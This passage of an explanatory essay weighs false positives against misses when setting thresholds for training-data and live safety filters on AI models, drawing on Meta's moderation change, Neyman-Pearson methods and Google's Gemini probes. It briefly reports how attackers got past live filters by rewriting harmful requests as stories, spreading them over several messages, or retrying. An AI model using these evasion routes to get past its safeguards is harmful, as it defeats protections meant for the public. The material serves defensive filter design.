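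Approval takes time, though, and not everyone can get it. In June, Anthropic promised that some biomedical researchers would get access in the coming weeks. When it released Fable 5.1, it had enrolled the first participants, in partnership with the US government, but only a set of American organisations could use the strongest model. By November 2026, life scientists could apply for Mythos 5.2. In the meantime, Anthropic offered researchers discounts and credits, mostly for models it had approved for biology. It also told applicants for its rare disease grants that projects likely to trigger the filter might get an exemption.

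OpenAI runs a similar scheme, the *Life Science Research Special Access Program*, for selected institutions that have a service agreement with the company. It reviews their biosafety and security controls before admitting them. OpenAI accepts that its standard safeguards can cause "high friction" for researchers doing useful work. A university laboratory can probably meet the program's conditions. A student, a retired scientist or a two-person company in a country without an agreement may not, and would then keep getting the filtered model however harmless their work is. The more developers rely on verified access, the less pressure they face to fix false positives for everyone else, because their most influential customers no longer see them.

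### Meta raises its threshold

Social media companies have been making the same trade-off for longer and on a far larger scale. In January 2025, Meta decided that its filters were removing too many harmless posts. Joel Kaplan, its chief global affairs officer, wrote in *More Speech and Fewer Mistakes* (2025) that Meta had removed millions of items a day in December 2024. These were less than 1% of everything people posted, but Meta thought one or two out of every ten removals might have been mistakes, which would mean a precision of 80% to 90%.

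Meta began to require much more confidence before its systems took down a post. At the same time, it limited automatic searches to the most serious violations, including terrorism, child sexual exploitation and fraud, and would wait for a user to report less serious ones. This roughly follows the cost rule, which sets a higher threshold where a miss does less damage. Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, acknowledged that Meta would "catch less bad stuff".

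Meta also loosened some of its rules, such as those on speech about immigration and gender. A post that counted as harmful under the old rules could be acceptable under the new ones, so any later fall in the number of mistakes would reflect both the new threshold and the new rules.

Meta published the first results in its integrity report for January to March 2025. It reported that mistakes in the United States had fallen by about half from the previous quarter. Prevalence, its estimate of how often users see content that breaks the rules, rose slightly in two categories. Bullying and harassment rose from 0.06–0.07% of views to 0.07–0.08%, and violent and graphic content rose from 0.06–0.07% to about 0.09%. Meta attributed part of the rise to a burst of such posts in March.

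The increase from 0.065% to 0.09% is small as a share of all views, but it means over a third more views of violent content, which is a lot on platforms with billions of users. The figures also exclude posts that the new rules allow, so they probably understate the increase in views of content that Meta would previously have removed.

The fall in mistakes is less impressive than it sounds, because a filter that removes less will make fewer mistakes even if it is no more accurate. WIRED calculated that Meta removed about 1.6 billion items worldwide in that quarter, a third fewer than the nearly 2.4 billion of the quarter before. Suppose that removals also fell by a third in the United States, and that 15 out of every 100 had previously been mistakes. Halving the mistakes would leave 7.5 out of about 67 removals, or 11%. Precision would have risen only from 85% to 89%, and most of the fall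 in mistakes would have come from removing less.

Meta's later figures fit this estimate. For the third quarter of 2025, it reported precision above 90% on Facebook and above 87% on Instagram. Both are at or near the top of the range it gave before the change.

Outside evidence on harm after the change is more limited. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated in early 2025 that Meta could stop acting on some 277 million harmful items a year. It projected this from the company's past removals, before anyone could know how the new policy would work. Advocacy groups surveyed about 7,000 users that year, and one in six reported being targeted with gender-based or sexual violence on Meta's platforms. Respondents chose to take part, so their experience may not be typical, and there was no matching survey from before the change.

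Meta's experience suggests that a company can quickly cut wrongful removals by raising a threshold, and that some harmful content then returns. How far this applies to chatbots depends on the kind of harm. A post does more damage as more people see it, so removing it after an hour can still prevent most of the harm. But a chatbot's answer may do its damage as soon as one person reads it.

Other users can also see a post and report it, which is why Meta could stop searching for minor violations. Nobody else sees a private conversation with a chatbot, so if someone asks for help with a weapon and gets it, the only person who could report the answer is the one who wanted it. Waiting for reports could work for answers that upset or insult the user, because the user then has a reason to complain.

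Wrongly blocking a question also does less harm than wrongly removing a post, as long as a comparable model will answer the question. The user can often ask another company's model within a minute, while someone whose post is removed can't reach the same friends by posting it elsewhere. But if another model will answer, the filter isn't keeping the answer from an attacker either.

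## How the two thresholds should differ

Elkan's cost rule makes three assumptions. One is that the filter's probabilities are true, and a developer can work around this by trying different thresholds on labelled examples. The other two cause more trouble, because the harm from training data doesn't add up document by document, and attackers on a live system look for whatever the filter misses. So the developer needs a different method at each stage as well as a different threshold.

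### Before training: measuring a curve

Suppose that 10,000 harmful documents would together cause 1,000 units of harm, and that a model trained on any 1,000 of them would learn 70% of what it would learn from them all. Removing the first 9,000 prevents 300 units of harm, or about 0.03 per document. Removing the last 1,000 prevents 700, or 0.7 per document. The cost rule requires a single value of C_FN, but the average of 0.1 is too high for the first 9,000 documents and too low for the last 1,000.

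If learning is this steep, a moderate threshold may be the worst choice, because it deletes plenty of harmless text and still leaves most of the target knowledge in the model. The developer would do better to filter very little or to filter until almost none of the target material is left. This is an inference from the Spanish experiment, and nobody has tested it on dangerous knowledge. Each false positive also does more damage as the threshold gets stricter, because fewer documents covering the same material remain.

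A safer method is to train small models on data filtered at several thresholds and test each one on both target and adjacent knowledge. Let T be the share of target knowledge left at a given threshold and A the share of adjacent knowledge lost. Let H be the harm that a model with all the target knowledge would do, and V the value of all the adjacent knowledge. The developer should then choose the threshold with the lowest total of

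H × T + V × A

The cost rule is the special case in which each document adds a fixed amount to T or A, whatever else is in the collection.

Rathi and Radford measured such a curve when they compared how much medicine and biology their models lost at different thresholds. But for their main experiments they used the threshold with the highest F1, so that they could compare filtering methods fairly. F1 weights precision and recall equally and leaves out H and V, so it's a poor way to choose a threshold for a real model. They also point out that their classifier labels words by whether they belong to medicine, which is only a stand-in for whether they help a model learn medicine. Testing the trained models measures the effect on learning directly.

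This method is weak because it uses a curve from small models to make a decision about a large one. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* leaves open whether larger models, which learn more from each example, need more extensive filtering.

Scale may also make deleted text more valuable. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) reports that using no filter can give the best language model when the developer has plenty of computation but limited text. This result is about filters for low-quality text, where there is no dangerous knowledge to remove, so it is relevant to V × A but not to H × T. It therefore doesn't contradict Rathi and Radford's finding that aggressive filters work better in larger models. A developer who is running out of text should expect false positives to be more damaging.

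### In live use: capping the false positives

The harm a live filter does to honest users is roughly proportional to the number of their requests it blocks. But blocking one biologist every time does more harm than blocking the same number of requests from different people.

Misses are harder to count because attackers change their requests. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) tested filters meant to stop Google's Gemini models from helping with cyberattacks. The chosen filter missed 8.6% of plain requests for help with an attack, but 42.5% of such requests when another model had rewritten them as stories. Trying repeatedly also helped attackers, even if they learned nothing from earlier attempts. An automated attacker that saw its earlier results did no better than one that started afresh each time.

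Honest users, by contrast, aren't trying to set off the filter, so last month's false-positive rate is a reasonable guide to next month's. This is a good reason to fix the false-positive rate at a tolerable level and then make the miss rate as low as possible. The method is called Neyman-Pearson classification, after the statisticians Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson. Tong, Feng and Li (2016), in *Neyman-Pearson (NP) Classification Algorithms and NP Receiver Operating Characteristics (NP-ROC)*, define it for any pair of errors. With the cap on false positives, it is:

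minimise the miss rate, subject to false-positive rate ≤ α

The developer doesn't have to quantify the harm from either error. *Tightening Control in Neyman–Pearson Linear Classification* (2026) gives disease screening as an example where this helps, since the anxiety and pain that a wrong result may cause are hard to quantify. The method also treats the base rate as unknown, as *A Framework for Characterization of Optimal Decision Rules in Hypothesis-Testing Problems* explains. That suits live filters, because no company knows how many attackers it will face.

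Under this method, the best filter flags an item when

f₁ / f₀ > η

Here f₁ is how likely such an item is to turn up among harmful items, f₀ is how likely it is among harmless ones, and the developer chooses η to meet the cap. The cost rule can take the same form. If the base rate is π, it flags the item when

f₁ / f₀ > (C_FP / C_FN) × (1 − π) / π

The two methods therefore rank items in the same order and differ only in where they set the threshold. Every cap also implies that one error is some number of times as bad as the other, whether or not the developer thought about it.

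In theory, the best filter may decide at random on items exactly at the threshold. Kramár and colleagues advise against random decisions in a live filter, because an attacker can keep sending the same request until it gets through.

A filter that stays under a false-positive cap on the sample used to set its threshold may exceed the cap on new data. Tong and colleagues simulated 1,000 data sets and set a threshold on each so that at most 5% of its harmless examples were flagged. The true false-positive rate was above 5% about half the time, because a sample is as likely to understate the rate as to overstate it. They correct for this by setting the threshold slightly higher. By their formula, a developer who wants to be 95% sure of staying under 0.1% needs at least 2,995 harmless examples, and with that minimum, the threshold must be high enough to flag none of them. With 100,000 examples,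 the filter may flag up to 83, rather than the 100 that would equal 0.1% of the sample.

This guarantee covers only data like the sample. Cunningham and colleagues aimed to refuse 0.1% of public conversations, and their filter refused a smaller share of real traffic. On other traffic, a filter might refuse more than its target.

### How Google weighted the errors

Kramár and colleagues didn't use a cap for their main results. Their filters were probes, and they chose each probe's threshold by minimising a weighted average of its error rates:

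- False positives on ordinary requests had a weight of 50.
- False positives on harmless security questions that resemble attacks had a weight of 2.
- Misses had a weight of 5.

They wanted to flag almost no ordinary requests but could accept flagging some harmless security questions. The weight of 2 seems to have mattered only when they scored the finished probes, because the data they used to choose the thresholds contained no harmless security questions.

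An earlier version gave misses a weight of 1. The team abandoned it because the miss rates were extremely high. The table shows how the same probe design did under each weighting:

| | Misses weighted 1 | Misses weighted 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary coding requests flagged | 0.21% | 0.7% |
| Harmless security questions flagged | 2.0% | 6.7% |
| Plain attacks missed | 16.7% | 8.6% |
| Attacks built up over several messages missed | 39.4% | 26.3% |
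| Attacks rewritten as stories missed | 69.6% | 42.5% |

The change roughly halved the misses on plain attacks but more than tripled the false alarms in both groups of harmless requests. The added false alarms mostly affected people who ask about security.

It may look as though Google considered a false alarm ten times as bad as a miss, but the weights apply to error rates and not to single errors. Harmless requests vastly outnumber attacks, so one percentage point of false positives is far more errors than one percentage point of misses. For one miss and one false positive, the weights of 5 and 50 imply

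C_FN / C_FP = (5 / 50) × (1 − π) / π

If one request in 100,000 is an attack, a miss counts about 10,000 times as much as a false alarm under these weights. If one request in 1,000 is an attack, it counts about 100 times as much. These base rates are illustrative, since the paper doesn't give Gemini's.

The team also tried hard caps on false positives and found them confusing, because a probe's score jumped as soon as it crossed the cap. That is a sensible objection when comparing hundreds of probes, some of which will fall just on either side of the cap, but it matters less to a company setting one threshold for one finished filter.

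### One example through both stages

All the numbers in this example are invented. A developer wants to keep dangerous virology out of a model. With all the target knowledge and no live filter, the model would cause 1,000 units of harm over its lifetime. Losing all the adjacent knowledge would do 400 units of harm to honest users. From trials on small models, the developer estimates that a lenient training-data filter would leave 60% of the target knowledge and destroy 2% of the adjacent knowledge. A moderate filter would leave 25% and destroy 8%, and a strict one would leave 10% and destroy 25%.

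The developer can also run a live filter. Its users will send 100 million harmless requests, and every 5,000 of these that the filter wrongly blocks count as one unit of loss. With a false-positive rate of 0.01%, the filter prevents 80% of the harm, even against attackers who keep trying, and its wrongful blocks cause 2 units of loss. With a rate of 0.05%, it prevents 95% of the harm and causes 10 units of loss. With a rate of 0.5%, it prevents 98% and causes 100 units.

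If s is the share of harm that the live filter prevents and B is the cost of its wrongful blocks, the total is

1,000 × T × (1 − s) + 400 × A + B

For the lenient training-data filter and a live false-positive rate of 0.05%, this gives 30 + 8 + 10 = 48. The table gives the total cost of every combination:

| Training-data filter | No live filter | Live filter at 0.01% | Live filter at 0.05% | Live filter at 0.5% |
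|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 202 | 60 | 120 |
| Lenient | 608 | 130 | 48 | 120 |
| Moderate | 282 | 84 | 54.5 | 137 |
| Strict | 200 | 122 | 115 | 202 |

A developer who keeps the model closed should choose the lenient training-data filter and the middle setting of the live filter, for a total cost of 48. For an open-weight model, only the column without a live filter applies, so the strict training-data filter is the best choice, at 200. If the developer built the model to stay closed and later released its weights, the cost would rise from 48 to 608.

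This difference arises because the live filter reduces the harm from anything the training-data filter missed. At the middle setting, it cuts the harm caused by a complete set of target knowledge from 1,000 units to 50. Deleting useful biology from the training data to prevent the remaining 50 is then rarely worthwhile. Once the weights are public, the harm returns to 1,000 units.

A closed model's weights may also leak. If the chance of this is q, the share of the harm that remains is

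(1 − q) × (1 − s) + q

With a 10% chance of a leak, this share rises from 5% to 14.5%. The moderate training-data filter then costs about 78 in total and the lenient one about 105, so even this modest risk justifies the stricter filter.

The best live setting depends on how large the potential harm is and how much of the target knowledge the training-data filter leaves in the model. With the lenient training-data filter, the 0.5% setting would be worthwhile only if the potential harm were more than five times as large. If the training-data filter left less than about 5% of the target knowledge, the 0.01% setting would be best, because the live filter would have little left to protect.

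The case for strict filtering also depends on how hard the removed knowledge is to restore. If attackers could restore half of what the filter removed from an open-weight model, the total loss would be nearly the same with the strict filter (650) as with the moderate one (657). If they could easily restore all of it, filtering would only hurt honest users.

The example assumes that harm rises in proportion to the knowledge a model contains. If a model is useless to an attacker until it contains nearly all of that knowledge, a moderate filter might be enough even for open weights.

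### How each filter affects the other

The example also assumes that the two filters fail independently, but they may not if the developer builds both from the same classifier. Suppose the training-data filter misses 10% of harmful topics and the live filter misses 5%. If the misses are unrelated, only 0.5% of harmful topics get past both. If both filters fail on the same unfamiliar wording, as many as 5% do, and the model can produce the most detail on those topics because material about them stayed in its training data. Nobody seems to have measured this overlap. A developer can probably reduce it by using different kinds of classifier, or at least different training examples, for the two filters.

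Filtering the training data could also affect a live filter that uses a probe to read the model's internal activity. Probes on Rathi and Radford's filtered models could tell medical words from other words almost as well as probes on unfiltered models, though not one branch of medicine from another. A live probe on a filtered model would therefore probably detect that a request was about virology but be worse at telling a dangerous question from a vaccine researcher's, so most of the extra false alarms would fall on specialists.

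Filtering the training data may also help the live filter. Rathi and Radford argue that a capable model that never learned a subject has to work through it at length in its written reasoning. This gives the live filter more text to judge. The benefit disappears if the model can reason without writing its steps down.

A company whose model can search the web needs a live filter strong enough to prevent misuse of what the model finds. That filter would make training-data filtering unnecessary if every exchange went through it and the weights never leaked. But the 11-month gap in Anthropic's filtering shows that exchanges can miss the live filter even at a careful company. In the formula above, q can also stand for the share of misuse that bypasses the live filter.

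### When each position is right

OpenAI deliberately removed too much from DALL-E 2's training data because a model learns something new more easily than it forgets. This is a good argument for a low threshold if the developer keeps the deleted material and can afford further training. The argument is weaker for losses that nobody notices, since the developer won't know to repair them.

Retraining is expensive, which supports OpenAI's side of the argument, because a miss costs more to fix than a false positive. If a model is small enough to retrain in a few days, the developer can start with a lenient filter and tighten it after testing.

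Wei prefers live filters, which a company can update. This makes sense for a closed model with search tools in a field where dangerous and useful knowledge overlap, as long as the weights stay secret. In the invented example, if greater overlap made every training-data filter destroy three times as much adjacent knowledge, the closed model would do best with no training-data filter. Even the open-weight developer should then choose the moderate filter, at a cost of 346, over the strict one, at 400.

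O'Brien and colleagues designed their filters for open-weight models and chose to delete too much rather than too little. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) make the general case for such caution in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, which comes from Concordia AI, a safety organisation, and Z.AI, a Chinese developer of open-weight models. The framework recommends treating an open-weight model as dangerous at a lower level of ability than a closed one, because there are no safeguards on the developer's servers to reduce the risk. It also recommends that developers test what a well-funded group could get out of the model by fine-tuning it, since one such group can remove the protections and publish the result for everyone.

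Tse and colleagues also give a reason for leniency. If an open-weight model only repeats what people can already get easily elsewhere, releasing it adds little risk. H is then small, and a strict filter removes useful knowledge for almost no benefit.

A developer who might ever publish a model's weights should filter its training data at the threshold suited to an open-weight model from the start, because a release can't be undone. A staged release gives some time to find mistakes. Z.AI first gave vetted security partners access to GLM-5.3, then opened it to more users, and published the weights only after finishing its safety tests. If Z.AI had found too much dangerous knowledge in those tests, it could still have kept the weights private.

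All of this applies mainly to filtering knowledge. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* concludes that filtering seems to work better on broad areas of knowledge than on narrower behaviours. A model may need some bad examples to refuse well when asked for insults or help with crimes, so the developer should set a higher training-data threshold for these behaviours and rely on later safety training and the live filter.

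Filtering training data can fail even when the target is knowledge. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* cites a test in which filtering was ineffective for gpt-oss, OpenAI's open-weight model, and suggests that filtering out a niche scientific topic gives less durable protection than filtering out a whole field. Developers rarely publish how much they removed, so it's hard to tell why one filter worked and another didn't.

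### Avoiding a single cut-off

A developer can leave some items undecided instead of deleting everything above one score and keeping everything below it. *Neyman-Pearson Classification with Indecisions* (2026) studies classifiers that do this, which makes it possible to cap both error rates among the items they decide. The caps have to be separate because a bad filter can have a low overall error rate. If ten requests in a million are harmful, a filter that lets everything through is wrong only 0.001% of the time.

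Kramár and colleagues did something similar with two thresholds. Their probe passed requests that scored below the lower threshold, blocked those above the upper one, and sent the rest to a larger model, Gemini 2.5 Flash. The combination made fewer weighted errors than either one alone, at about a fiftieth of the larger model's cost, though the margins of error were wide. Sending more requests to the larger model eventually made the results worse, because the probe was better at the easy cases.

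Uncertain training documents can wait much longer for a decision than a live request can. The filtering run in *Deep Ignorance* took about a day and a half on 80 of Nvidia's H100 chips, and most of the computation went to the second classifier, which read only the documents flagged by the keyword list. A third classifier that used ten times as much computation per document and read a tenth of the flagged documents would double the computation for the second stage, but filtering would still take less than 2% of what training needs. The developer would have to test the third classifier on real web pages first, since a more powerful second classifier ruined Chen and colleagues' filter.

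False positives do less harm if the developer replaces the removed text. O'Brien and colleagues replaced the removed documents with ones that their keyword list had flagged but their second classifier had approved, which kept the share of scientific text about the same. A developer who does this can set a lower threshold, as long as there is enough suitable text to avoid repeating the same documents too many times. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* cites earlier work that found diminishing returns after about four passes.

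The replacements should also be true. O'Brien and colleagues added false versions of the dangerous papers in the last phase of pretraining. One set contained errors that a non-expert wouldn't notice, and the other replaced much of the content with school-level cell biology. Neither clearly improved on filtering alone, and the false text often raised the filtered models' scores on the weapons questions. The team suspects that this text made the models familiar enough with biology to guess better.

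O'Brien proposes a filtered version for general users and a second version for registered specialists. This proposal goes further because it lets a developer use different training data for different users. The two versions split before chat and safety training, and each then goes through that training separately.

The general version can have a lower threshold because the people who most need the deleted knowledge can get it from the specialist version. In the invented example, suppose registered specialists would otherwise bear three quarters of the harm from losing adjacent knowledge, and misuse of their version adds 5 units to the total. The moderate training-data filter is then the best one for the closed model, and the total falls from 48 to 35.5. The plan is worthwhile if the extra training and the checks on users add less than 12.5 units.

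Rathi and Radford suggest a similar arrangement for closed models. Both proposals require the deleted knowledge to be easy for the developer to restore but hard for an attacker. These aims conflict, since the same training restores it for either of them. The developer's main advantage is that it already has the deleted text sorted, while an attacker has to collect it. A developer who publishes that text loses this advantage, and O'Brien and colleagues kept theirs private.

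The second version is also a more attractive target for theft, and it still needs a live filter because users' accounts can be stolen. People who need specialist knowledge but can't register would be worse off than under a single lenient filter. The potential gain is larger for open-weight developers, who could publish the general version and keep the specialist one on their own servers. On the same assumptions, the cost of an open release with the strict filter would fall from 200 to 130.
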